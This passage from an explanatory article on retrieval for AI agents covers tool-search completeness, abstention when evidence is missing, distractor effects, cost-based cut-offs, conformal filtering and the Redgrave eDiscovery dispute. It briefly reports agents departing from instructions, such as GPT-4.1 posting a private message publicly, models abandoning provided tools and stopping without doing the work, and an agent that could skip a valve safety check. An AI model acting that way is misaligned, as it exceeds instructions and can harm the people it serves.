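At 90% recall, almost half of the tasks that need six tools would lack at least one of them, assuming the search finds or misses each tool independently. To find all six for 90% of these tasks, the search would need a 98.3% chance of finding each tool.

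In practice, misses are rarely independent. If the search tends to miss several tools on the same task, completeness is higher than 53%, up to 90%. If it never misses two tools on the same task, completeness falls to 40%. Recall alone therefore leaves a lot of uncertainty about how many tasks an agent can finish.

Zhang's October 2026 comparison of search methods shows how much an average can hide. It used ToolRet, a public benchmark with 7,961 queries and 44,453 tools, and searched for each query only among the tools from the same source dataset. Just over half of the queries need one tool. This is completeness at 10, by the number of tools needed:

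| Search method | 1 tool | 2 tools | 3 tools | 4 or more | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-base embeddings | 67.2% | 42.6% | 16.9% | 12.9% | 50.7% |
| e5-base embeddings | 63.5% | 40.5% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 48.1% |
| COLT, first stage only | 64.2% | 52.5% | 23.4% | 12.9% | 52.3% |
| Split the request, then search | 66.4% | 45.0% | 23.3% | 16.9% | 52.0% |
| Graph-of-Skills, no language model | 58.3% | 25.5% | 9.2% | 7.9% | 40.2% |

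When a request needs four or more tools, bge-base finds all of them only about one time in eight, while the last column alone would suggest half the time. Its recall on those requests is 45.9%, so it often finds some of the tools but rarely all of them.

The best method also depends on how many tools a request needs. Bge-base is best or tied for best when one tool is enough, but COLT and splitting the request both do better when it needs two or three. COLT was trained on data that overlaps with part of ToolRet. When Zhang removed that part, COLT still led on requests that need several tools, but by a smaller margin (34.7% against 31.7%).

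### Six ways to find a set of tools

Zhang then compared six types of search on two collections where nearly every request needs several tools. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and its 345 test queries each need between 2 and 12 functions, with a median of 6. MCP-Bench has 103 usable tasks and 257 tools from real servers. The six types work as follows:

- **Flat search** compares the request directly with every tool description, using BM25 or embeddings.
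- **Decomposition** has a language model split the request into parts, then searches for each part.
- **Hierarchical search**, represented by AnyTool, has language model agents choose apps or servers and then look for functions inside them.
- **Server-then-tool search**, represented by MCP-Zero, has a language model describe the kind of server and operation it needs. Software then finds matching servers and picks tools from them.
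- **Dependency-graph search**, represented by Graph-of-Skills, follows links between tools, such as when one tool's output is another's input.
- **Set-level search**, represented by COLT and HYSET, learns from past requests which tools belong together.

These are the results with a cut-off of 16 tools:

| Search method | AppWorld completeness | AppWorld recall | MCP-Bench completeness | MCP-Bench recall | Median model calls per query (AppWorld / MCP-Bench) |
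|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.0% | 18.8% | 12.6% | 39.5% | 0 / 0 |
| bge-base | 2.0% | 19.0% | 27.2% | 67.6% | 0 / 0 |
| e5-base | 6.4% | 33.6% | 33.0% | 71.7% | 0 / 0 |
| Decomposition | 3.5% | 41.7% | 35.9% | 77.6% | 1 / 1 |
| AnyTool | 30.1% | 75.7% | 39.8% | 78.3% | 31 / 38 |
| MCP-Zero | 0.0% | 23.4% | 24.3% | 63.8% | 1 / 1 |
| Graph-of-Skills | 9.6% | 36.6% | 24.3% | 53.6% | 0 / 0 |
| COLT | 32.8% | 70.2% | 58.3% | 88.7% | 0 / 0 |
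| HYSET, simplified | 0.0% | 21.3% | 3.9% | 14.8% | 0 / 0 |

Decomposition more than doubled bge-base's recall on AppWorld but increased completeness by only 1.5 points. Only COLT and AnyTool found the full set of tools for more than a tenth of AppWorld queries, and both failed to do so for about two-thirds. HYSET's result does not represent the full method because its developers had not released part of the training code.

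COLT needs no language model when it searches, but it needs labelled queries for training. Zhang used 90 for AppWorld and about 75 at a time for MCP-Bench, and a company with a new set of tools may have none. AnyTool needs no training, but it took about five minutes per query and used roughly 100,000 tokens on AppWorld. The definitions of every AppWorld function total only about 65,000 tokens, so reading the whole catalogue once would take fewer tokens than searching it this way. However, an agent that keeps the catalogue in its context window processes those tokens again at every step.

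Requests that span several services are especially difficult. On MCP-Bench, COLT's completeness was 78.2% for tasks on one server, 46.7% for two and 16.7% for three. AnyTool reached 27.8% on the three-server tasks, though there were only 18 such tasks.

### How each method fails

Zhang classified the missing AppWorld functions as targets or prerequisites. A target is a function whose output no other required function uses, while a prerequisite supplies something that another function needs. If the plant's engineer asks an assistant to close the work order for V-101, the function that closes work orders is the target, and the function that looks up the work order's number is a prerequisite.

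Flat search and Graph-of-Skills usually missed a target, so the agent would lack the function the request was about. In 162 of its 241 incomplete results, AnyTool instead found every target but missed a prerequisite of a function it had found. Such dependencies are common in practice. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* reports that 504 of the 1,181 tools in Arcade's own toolkits need an identifier that only an earlier call can provide.

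Of the functions COLT missed, 58% on AppWorld and 90% on MCP-Bench ranked between 17th and 50th, so a higher cut-off or a good reranker could recover many of them. This would not help MCP-Zero, whose AppWorld lists never had more than 12 functions. For half or more of the queries, the language model had asked for only one tool, although most queries needed several.

Following links from a target to its prerequisites might fix AnyTool's failures, but only where those links exist. None of the MCP-Bench tools declares what its output contains, so Graph-of-Skills could not derive any links automatically. Adding 254 links proposed by a language model raised completeness from 19.4% to 24.3%. On AppWorld, where automatic links were available, using a language model to build the graph lowered recall from 47.4% to 36.6%.

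### Does an incomplete set stop the agent?

In the 60-task test mentioned earlier, Zhang ran AppWorld's standard agent twice on each task, once with exactly the required functions and once with COLT's top 16. The agent could call no other functions except a few that supply the user's account details.

| | Tasks | Solved with COLT's results | Solved with the required functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLT's set was complete | 21 | 21 | 20 |
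| COLT's set was incomplete | 39 | 2 | 26 |

With COLT's results, the agent also took more steps (a median of 32 compared with 19) and used about twice as many input tokens. In the formula above, c is 35%, s₁ is 100% and s₀ is 5%, which gives the overall success rate of 38%.

The comparison between complete and incomplete sets is observational, because Zhang did not assign tasks to the two groups at random. The tasks with incomplete sets were harder, since the agent solved only 67% of them when it had the required functions, compared with 95% of the others, but difficulty explains only a small part of the gap. The main reason for caution is that the agent could not search again. An agent that can do so when it notices a missing function should do better.

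The comparison of search methods has limits too. Zhang used small embedding models, and larger ones do better on ToolRet. DeepSeek-V3.2 performed every step that needed a language model, so a stronger model might improve AnyTool in particular. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.1 lowered average success by 37.6 points for gateways that require a search, but only 11.9 points for those that list every tool. The required tool sets for MCP-Bench come from the plans used to create the tasks, and other sets might also work.

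### Should the agent plan before it searches?

Instead of searching with the user's words, an agent can first plan which tools it needs. At Apple, Zhang, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Plan or Retrieve First?*, compared the two approaches on a catalogue of 46,984 functions. In the planning version, Gemini 2.5 Flash invented names for the tools it expected to need and gave a reason for each, then searched for real tools that resembled them. Recall at 5 was:

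| Type of request | Search with the request | Plan, then search |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | 37.2% | 28.9% |
| Several tools in one category | 14.3% | 18.8% |
| Several tools across categories | 16.0% | 17.2% |

The benchmark uses "tool" for a bundle of related functions, so even requests for one tool needed about five functions on average. The difference in the last row could be due to chance, and it was reversed with another model, gpt-oss-120b.

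Planning hurts when a useful word from the request is dropped. For a request about crime news in Germany, the model invented `news_article_search_api` and missed German Police and Crime News Live, which a direct search found by its name. It helps to plan when a request has several distinct parts. For a trip to London that involved hotels, currency and internet addresses, planning found half of the required functions, while a direct search focused on hotels and found none.

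Planning also used 75% to 104% more tokens and added a delay. For requests within one category, a direct search that returned ten results had about the same recall as a planned search that returned five. A team that can work with a longer list may therefore get similar recall without planning, though with lower precision.

Recall falls under both approaches as the catalogue grows, which can also happen with documents. For single-tool requests, direct search had a recall of 64.6% among 1,000 functions and 37.5% among all 46,984.

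As with documents, repeated searches can find much more than a single one. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) simulates a software company with 18,505 tools. Searching with the task description found only 16.2% of the labelled tools in the top 20 results. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own queries during the task, it found 44.9%, even though it retrieved only 13.5 tools on average. Stronger models also worked out from one tool what else they needed. In one case, an agent found a tool for sending messages, saw that it required a username, and searched for a tool to look up usernames.

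*Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* describes Arcade's recommender, which lets an agent search for several tasks in one call and returns five tools for each. It combines keyword and semantic search with a reranker. On ToolRet, its completeness at 10 was 45.2%, compared with 28.8% for BM25. In work sessions with the coding agent Codex, the first call returned every required tool in 304 of 327 cases (93%), but the search was much easier because there were only 100 tools to choose from.

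In the other sessions, the first search missed 24 required tool calls. Thirteen never appeared in any search, and ten appeared later, when the agent described a task it had not mentioned at first. Arcade attributes only one miss to the recommender and most of the rest to how the agent divided the work. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it is consistent with MCP-Zero requesting too few tools. Overall, agents completed 276 of the 327 sessions with the recommender and 273 with a list of all 100 tools, so the misses had no visible effect on completion.

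### Tools that would have worked just as well

Benchmarks can understate recall by treating a suitable tool as a miss. A request for historical events on a certain date might have five suitable tools in the catalogue, of which the benchmark labels only one as correct. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, looked for such alternatives in 7,360 queries from ToolRet:

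1. One language model split each query into parts, with one part for each labelled tool.
2. An embedding model retrieved 20 candidates for each part, and another language model judged whether each could replace the labelled tool.
3. A third language model checked whether the replacements would work together. For example, a login from one platform can't be used on another.

About 68% of the parts had at least one alternative, and the average query had 5.3 acceptable combinations of tools instead of one. For 14.5% of the queries with an alternative, the top ten included an alternative but not the labelled tool. The original benchmark counts these as misses.

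Correcting the labels raised completeness by less than you might expect from these numbers. Average completeness at 10 across the benchmark's three categories rose from 46.6% to 52.3% for Qwen3-Embedding-4B and from 40.1% to 44.5% for BM25. The corrections had a larger effect on comparisons between models. A version of Qwen3-Embedding-4B trained on tool data led the original by 7.2 points on nDCG@10 before the corrections and by 3.8 points after them. Some of the apparent benefit of training had come from learning which of several suitable tools the benchmark happened to label.

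The corrected figures may be too high, because language models judged the alternative tools from their documentation without running them. In a separate test on 568 tasks, agents given alternative tools succeeded slightly more often than agents given the original ones, which suggests that many alternatives do work. The list of alternatives may also be incomplete, because Qwen3-Embedding-4B proposed all the candidates and any it could not find were never labeled. This may help explain why it and the larger model in its family gained the most from the correction.

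Alternative tools may also explain why two studies appear to conflict. In Zhang's test, agents almost always failed if they lacked a required function. In Esfandiarpoor and colleagues' test, GPT-5 found only 58.7% of the labelled tools but scored 52.3 out of 100, close to the 54.5 it scored when it had them all. GPT-5 could search repeatedly, use general tools such as Python, and choose from many tools with overlapping functions. AppWorld rarely offers a substitute, and Zhang's agent could not search again. Whether missing a tool makes an agent fail can therefore depend on the catalogue. Weaker agents may also be less able to work around a missing tool. GPT-5-mini found 32.8% of the labelled tools and scored 32.1, compared with 49.3 when it had them all.

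### What agents do without the right tool

When a search misses the right tool, agents often use a similar one. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues examined tasks that GPT-4.1 completed when given the right tools but failed when it had to search for them. In a third of these failures, the model found a tool that looked relevant and departed from the task's instructions. For example, it was supposed to send a direct message but first found a tool for posting to a channel, so it posted the message there and tagged the recipient, making a private message visible to everyone in the channel.

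In half of the failures, however, GPT-4.1 had found the correct tools but did not fully follow the instructions. Search errors caused fewer failures than the researchers had expected. By contrast, Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute nearly half of all failures to retrieval errors in *LiveMCPBench*, which has 95 everyday tasks and 527 tools. Both studies tested models from 2025. The difference may come from the tasks or from how each team classified errors, so neither share is a reliable estimate for another system.

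Agents are more likely to use the wrong tool if it looks plausible. Zhang and colleagues at Apple looked at requests for which the search had missed every required function. When a request needed several tools in one category, the model declined to choose a tool 47% of the time after a direct search, but 27% after planning first. They suggest that the direct search returned obviously unrelated tools, while the planned search returned unsuitable tools that looked convincing. They examined the model's plans without running any tools, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes an error message would have exposed.

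Other agents improvise or give up. On cloud management tasks, GPT-4.1 and o3 often ignored an instruction to use the provided tools and tried command-line programs instead. When those failed, they described a solution in general terms and stopped. This is less harmful than taking the wrong action, as long as the user notices that the agent hasn't done the work.

### When the missing tool is a safety check

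None of these studies measured how often a search misses a tool for a safety check or an approval. Their results may not apply to these tools, because this kind of miss is harder to notice. An agent that lacks a work order's number gets an error when it tries to close the order, which gives it a reason to search again, but an agent that doesn't find the tool for a safety check may finish the task without any error.

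Suppose the plant has one tool that opens a valve remotely and another that checks whether anyone is working on the pipe. A search for "open valve" might return only the first. A benchmark that tests whether the valve ends up open would still count the task as a success. Labels based on which tools supply each other's inputs would also leave out the second tool, because the command to open the valve doesn't need its output.

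The company can avoid relying on search for the safety check by exempting it from deferral, so that the tool is always in the context window. The agent might still not use it, so a stronger protection is to have the software run the check before it carries out the command. Arcade's gateway does this for permissions. Before each call, it verifies that the user has consented to the service and that the agent is allowed to use the tool, whatever the agent found in its search.

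## How much should a search let through?

For the plant's valve question, returning all 10,000 reports gives perfect recall but only 0.5% precision, while returning a single correct report gives 100% precision but only 2% recall. The best cut-off depends on how much harm a missing item does compared with a surplus one. When the results go to a language model, part of that harm comes from how the model handles missing or surplus items in its context.

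### What a model does when evidence is missing

If a search has missed what an answer needs, the model should usually abstain and say that it doesn't have enough information. To test whether models do this, researchers need to know whether the retrieved text was enough. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because this could be Paris, Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Checking sufficiency doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a model can do it while a system is running. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

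This check works better for questions that need one fact than for questions that need every item. If 50 reports describe the valve failing and a search returns 40 of them, "40 times" is a plausible answer to how often it failed, and nothing in those 40 reports shows that ten are missing.

The leading models of 2024 often gave wrong answers when the context was insufficient. But they answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, sometimes by guessing between two options or by combining partial evidence with what they had learned in training. A system that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency check with the model's confidence, which raised the share of its answers that were correct by 2% to 10%.

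They also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieved text and on 52% with it. They suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident. Some of the drop in abstention is desirable, though, because the retrieved text let the model answer questions it otherwise couldn't.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, avoided this ambiguity by testing abstention only on questions that the models should not have been able to answer. Their search collection was the wiki of the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025. They tested 27 models on 300 questions about features that the wiki documented later, and on 700 questions that the old pages do answer. Averages over all models and settings were:

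| | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search, five passages | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further rounds of search | 46.4% | 69.3% |

A single search more than tripled correct abstention, so search results can help a model recognize when it lacks the information to answer. Even then, the models answered more than 40% of the time when they should have abstained. Further searching lowered correct abstention by ten points and hardly changed accuracy. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching again it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

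Retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered correct abstention, as did adding query rewriting and reranking. The experiment can't show whether the drop after repeated searches came from the follow-up queries or the additional text. But the results suggest that related passages can make a miss harder to notice, because they give the model something to answer from.

Some models denied that what they were asked about existed. When asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides, Qwen3 32B replied that the game had no such item and that it would provide zero. An assistant makes the same mistake if its search finds no record and it tells the plant's engineer that none exists. The prompt did not warn the models that the game might have changed, and Thakur and colleagues did not test whether a warning would help.

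A newer model won't necessarily solve this problem. Across 27 models, correct abstention was not significantly associated with size or release date, although 20 of the models had open weights and the strongest current models may do better. Without search, turning on step-by-step reasoning lowered correct abstention for 8 of 13 models and raised it for none. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than their ordinary counterparts. Special training raised one small model's correct abstention from 36% to 89%, but the model then attempted only 44% of the answerable questions.

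Prompts are also an unreliable fix. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), an added instruction made open models abstain more often, but they did not follow the confidence threshold in the prompt. Wording can have large unintended effects. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models on inconclusive evidence. gpt-oss abstained 41 points more often when the user insisted on a claim, and Gemma abstained 32 points less often after a confident earlier reply from the assistant.

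### What surplus items do to an answer

Surplus items can make an answer worse, just as surplus tools can make it harder to choose the right one. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, tested whether this harm comes from added length or from resemblance to the relevant document. They asked three models 270 questions about long documents. The models saw either the source document alone, or the source with two or four others. These were either look-alikes on the same topic or unrelated documents of similar length. Accuracy with four added documents was:

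| Model | Source alone | Four look-alikes added | Four unrelated documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

Look-alike documents lowered gpt-5-mini's score by almost six points, while unrelated documents lowered it by less than two. The difference between the two kinds was statistically significant for this model when the tests with two and four documents were pooled. But four look-alikes lowered gemini-3.5-flash's score slightly less than four unrelated documents did. None of the three models lost much more than six points.

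Distractors can do more damage in a long context. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) placed one correct passage among distractors in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They kept the length fixed and varied the share of distractors that were on topic. In one test, the first 10% of on-topic distractors caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy. If each had done equal harm, they would have caused 10%.

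Their explanation is based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its context against each other. In simplified form:

attention on the correct passage = its weight ÷ total weight of everything in the context

Suppose the correct passage has a weight of 1, each look-alike has 0.4 and each unrelated passage has 0.001. Among 100 unrelated passages, the correct one gets 1 ÷ 1.1, or 91% of the attention. If look-alikes replace ten of the unrelated passages, it gets 1 ÷ 5.09, or 20%. If they replace all 100, it gets 1 ÷ 41, or 2%. The first ten look-alikes therefore reduce its share by 71 percentage points, and the other 90 reduce it by only 17.

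Removing only some of the look-alikes may therefore achieve little. Gao and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly by shortening the context, and that removing look-alikes brought a substantial benefit only when almost none remained. They tested open models, and stronger models may be less affected.

The order of the results seems to matter less when the list is short. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) tested 11 model configurations on prompts with ten items and found no sign that models overlooked the middle ones. The proportion of relevant items had a larger effect. On longer texts, *MGAL* (2026) found that accuracy on word and paragraph tasks was still lowest when the answer was in the middle. A system returning a long list should avoid putting its best results in the middle.

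### When everything fits in the context window

If a collection fits in the context window, a team can skip the search and give the model everything. A window of one million tokens could hold up to 1,250 of the plant's reports at 800 tokens each. The model then receives every relevant report, but it has to find the relevant passages itself and can overlook some.

Models have improved quickly at this task. *Context Rot*, by Chroma, which sells search software, tested 18 models from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. In a harder test, the model must find a particular one of eight similar passages, or "needles", hidden in a long text. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* listed scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at one million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 at 512,000 to one million.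 By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's eight-needle test at 512,000 to one million tokens, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

A model that can find one specified passage may still fail to find everything that meets a more complicated condition. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on 9 of 12 kinds of task, but its performance fell sharply as the tasks became harder. In their reasoning, some open models found the right place in the text, expressed doubt about it, and then repeated the same line over and over.

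Searching can also work better than reading everything. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), which uses very long documents, the best search agent outperformed Claude Opus 4.6 reading the text in one go. But search made answers worse when it missed a required page or returned distracting material.

Letting more text through can also increase token use without improving accuracy. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tests models on questions about the output of a chemistry simulator. When GPT-5.4 could see more of the long outputs at once, its average input rose from 155,000 to 410,000 tokens per question, while accuracy fell from 64.9% to 59.5%. That drop is two of 37 questions, so the result is better evidence of higher token use than of lower accuracy. *You don't need long context* (2026) tested agents that had to condense older material when their context reached a limit. On long tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did at least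 as well as normal at every limit. Claude Opus 4.5 lost accuracy only at the tightest limit, 16,000 tokens, and the loss was only 1.2 points.

A search leaves a set of excluded items from which a team can draw an audit sample, but a model that reads the whole collection at once leaves no record of which passages it overlooked. The team can instead have the model judge each report separately and record a decision. This processes roughly as many input tokens as reading the collection once, keeps each context short, and produces a list of rejected reports that someone can check.

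### Weighing a miss against a surplus item

These results don't point to one cut-off that suits every search, but a team that can estimate the two costs can calculate its own. Call the cost of including an irrelevant item C_extra and the cost of leaving out a relevant item C_miss. If an item has a probability p of being relevant, including it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_extra, and leaving it out has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Including the item is cheaper when:

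p > C_extra ÷ (C_extra + C_miss)

If a miss and a surplus item do equal harm, the threshold is 50%. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a surplus item, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%.

Suppose the plant can sort its 10,000 reports into five groups by their probability of being relevant. Adding one group at a time gives:

| Group added | Probability of relevance | Total returned | Relevant reports returned | Precision | Recall |
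|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 reports | 90% | 30 | 27 | 90% | 54% |
| 20 reports | 60% | 50 | 39 | 78% | 78% |
| 40 reports | 20% | 90 | 47 | 52% | 94% |
| 100 reports | 2% | 190 | 49 | 26% | 98% |
| 9,810 reports | 0.01% | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 100% |

If a miss and a surplus report are equally bad, the search should return the first 50 reports. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10% and the search should return 90. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1% and the search should return 190. That leaves 141 surplus reports and one miss, which together are as bad as 141 + 99 = 240 surplus reports. Stopping at 90 would leave 43 surplus reports and three misses, which are as bad as 43 + 3 × 99 = 340. The 1% threshold applies to the least likely report returned, so precision over all 190 is still 26%.

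The last group contains one relevant report among 9,810. At $8 per million input tokens, having a model judge the whole group would cost about $63. Checking them all is worthwhile if missing the relevant report would cost the plant more than that, and if the model recognises it and rejects nearly all the others. C_extra is so low because the rejected reports never enter the context in which the model writes its answer.

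The rule needs probabilities, but search scores don't provide them. A cosine similarity of 0.8 does not mean that a passage has an 80% chance of being relevant. To convert scores into probabilities, a team can judge the relevance of a sample of items at each score level.

The rule also assumes that all misses are equally harmful and that all surplus items are equally harmful. But if the first few look-alikes cause most of the loss in accuracy, as Gao and colleagues found, letting in more may do little further harm. Missing a second copy of a report also matters less than missing the only report of a fault.

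### Why one F1 score hides the choice

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every cut-off. The table above gives five points on such a curve. If one search's curve is above another's throughout, the first search is better however the team weighs missed results against irrelevant ones. If the curves cross, the better search depends on how much recall the team needs. A single point from each search can't show whether one is better or just has a looser cut-off.

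People often combine precision and recall into one number, the F-beta score:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, this is the F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight. A higher β favours recall, because each missed item counts β² times as much as each surplus one. F2 therefore treats a miss as four times as bad as a surplus item. To treat it as 99 times as bad, β would have to be about 10.

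| Reports returned | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 54% | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 78% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 90 | 94% | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 190 | 98% | 0.41 | 0.63 |

F1 is highest when the search returns 50 reports, and F2 is highest at 90. F1 is about 0.67 at both 30 and 90 reports, but the shorter list misses 23 relevant reports and the longer one misses three, so F1 alone isn't enough to tell these searches apart.

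### Conformal filtering

When the consequences of search errors are hard to estimate, a team can set a minimum recall and make the search as precise as possible while meeting it. *ConRAD* (Horchidan, Zeiher and colleagues, 2026) does this for multi-step database queries. In an example with 750 correct answers, a model with no calibrated threshold achieved 92% recall and 58% precision. Given a recall target of 90%, ConRAD met it with 94% precision.

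ConRAD builds on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to choose a threshold. Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, use a simpler version to filter search results before a model reads them:

1. Run a set of calibration queries, split the results into short snippets and label which snippets are relevant.
2. Give each relevant snippet a score, where lower means closer to the query. One option is 1 minus the cosine similarity.
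3. Choose an acceptable miss rate, α. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new query, keep every retrieved snippet whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 relevant calibration snippets and a miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. A new relevant snippet is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so it has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below the threshold. This probability is called coverage. The guarantee holds even when the scores are poor, but the filter then has to keep more unneeded snippets to reach the same coverage.

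The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration snippets and the new one could swap places without changing the probabilities. This condition may fail if the plant calibrates its filter on questions about valves and then uses it for questions about wiring. In *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) tested a related method on data unlike its calibration examples, and coverage fell short of the target by up to 12.7 percentage points.

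Chakraborty and colleagues tested their filter on two collections, with different topics for calibration and testing. They report that at coverage targets of 80% or more, the filter based on embeddings removed 25% to 55% of the retrieved snippets and still met its targets. On one collection, a simple cut-off that kept the top 30 snippets for each query removed 30% of the text but kept only 76% of the relevant snippets. With a coverage target of 90%, the conformal filter removed 35% on the same collection. Answer scores rose slightly, from 0.69 without filtering to 0.72 at the 95% target and 0.70 at 90%. At 80%, the score was 0.68, not significantly different from no filtering.

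Coverage in these results is the probability that the filter keeps a retrieved snippet that Llama 3.3 70B, which supplied the labels, would call relevant. It doesn't count relevant items that the search missed. If the plant's search finds 80% of the relevant reports and a filter keeps 95% of those, overall recall is 76%. Coverage also leaves out relevant snippets that Llama labelled irrelevant, though people checked a tenth of the labels. It is an average, so the filter can keep every relevant snippet for one query and lose several for another.

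Coverage guarantees can also differ in what they cover. Jenkins and Cardei's main method aims to keep at least one passage that supports a claim, if the search found any, so it calibrates on the best-scoring supporting passage for each claim. A stricter version calibrates on the worst-scoring one, so that it keeps all the supporting passages with the chosen probability. The main method's guarantee corresponds to hit rate and the stricter one to completeness, so 90% coverage means much less for the main method. In a small end-to-end test, when the search had missed the evidence, the main method sometimes reached a verdict from passages that were not evidence.

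### The Redgrave dispute

A legal dispute from 2026 shows how much the choice of cut-off can affect a comparison. In June, Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave compared two ways to find relevant documents for a lawsuit, using 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document counted as relevant only if it contained evidence that the company had followed, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules.

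One method was aiR, a product from the software company Relativity, in which a language model labels every document according to written instructions. The other was Relativity's older active learning tool, RAL. As reviewers label documents, RAL learns from their decisions and chooses which documents they should read next. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either method's labels, and found 73 relevant. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, give these results with 95% confidence intervals:

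| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| aiR | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) |
| RAL and reviewers | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |

In the sample, aiR flagged 224 documents and found 64 of the 73 relevant ones. RAL and the reviewers flagged 120 and found 47. RAL has the higher F1, at 0.49 against 0.43, but aiR has the higher F2, at 0.62 against 0.57. aiR found 17 more relevant documents than RAL but also flagged 87 more irrelevant ones, about five for each additional relevant one. On these figures, aiR is the better choice if missing a relevant document is more than about five times as bad as flagging an irrelevant one.

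In *Results Are In*, published on Relativity's website, Keeling argues that a miss does do that much harm in many high-stakes cases, because a single document can change a legal strategy. Only about 1% of the documents that aiR rejected were relevant, compared with 3% for the other method. aiR also took 18 hours of a lawyer's time, while the reviewers needed 1,123 hours. When the expert reviewed 151 documents that only aiR had marked relevant a second time, now with its explanations, he changed his mind about ten. Cimplifi supplied the reviewers, and its *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) adds that they didn't know they were part of a study, so they had no reason to work differently from usual.

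Cormack and Grossman reply that the two recall figures come from different tasks. A document counted as found by RAL only if a reviewer also accepted it, while aiR's labels counted without a human check. When they required a reviewer's approval for both, recall was 64% for RAL and 59.5% for aiR. Without that requirement, it was 97.2% for RAL and 88% for aiR. But RAL had sent the reviewers 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection, so its precision at 97.2% recall would be only about 9%. Cormack and Grossman accept that handing over or reviewing so many documents would probably be disproportionate.

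They also point out that the reviewers rejected about a third of the documents that the expert accepted as relevant, and that the expert rejected 61% of those the reviewers accepted. Disagreement on this scale is common among professional reviewers. The recall gap could therefore reflect how closely the person who wrote aiR's instructions agreed with the expert, rather than how well the technology works.

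Finally, the two methods used different cut-offs. To reach 88% recall, aiR had to include documents it had labelled marginal and those on which it had returned an error. A stricter setting agreed better with the expert overall. Cormack and Grossman say aiR offers only these two useful settings and no principled way to choose between them. They report that their own method, S-CAL, matched aiR at both settings after learning from 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions. They have an interest in that result, as Relativity has in the original one.

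The expert's labels are not a perfect standard either. Cameron notes in *Gen AI TAR* that the ten changed decisions mean the expert had missed at least 12% of the relevant documents by his own later standard. The second look covered only documents that aiR had accepted and the expert had rejected, so it could credit aiR with more relevant documents but could not reveal any that both had missed. Without another expert, it is also unclear whether he was right to change his mind after reading aiR's explanations.

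The reply makes a strong case that RAL's software did not cause most of the misses. The software put nearly all of the relevant documents in front of the reviewers, who then rejected about a third of them. Cameron reports that the team's own quality check still put recall at 100%, because it could not detect these rejections. Keeling's comparison is still useful to a law firm that would otherwise hire such a team, because the work it paid for would include the reviewers' mistakes. The saving in lawyers' time does not depend on whose definition of relevance is right, but Relativity would not tell Cormack and Grossman what aiR costs to run beyond a subscriber's allowance.

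## How can sampling bound what was missed?

In the Redgrave dispute, the expert's random sample revealed relevant documents that reviewers had rejected, which the review team's quality check had not, because the sample included rejected documents. Judging only the retrieved items, however carefully, gives no useful bound on the number missed.

### Why judging the results is not enough

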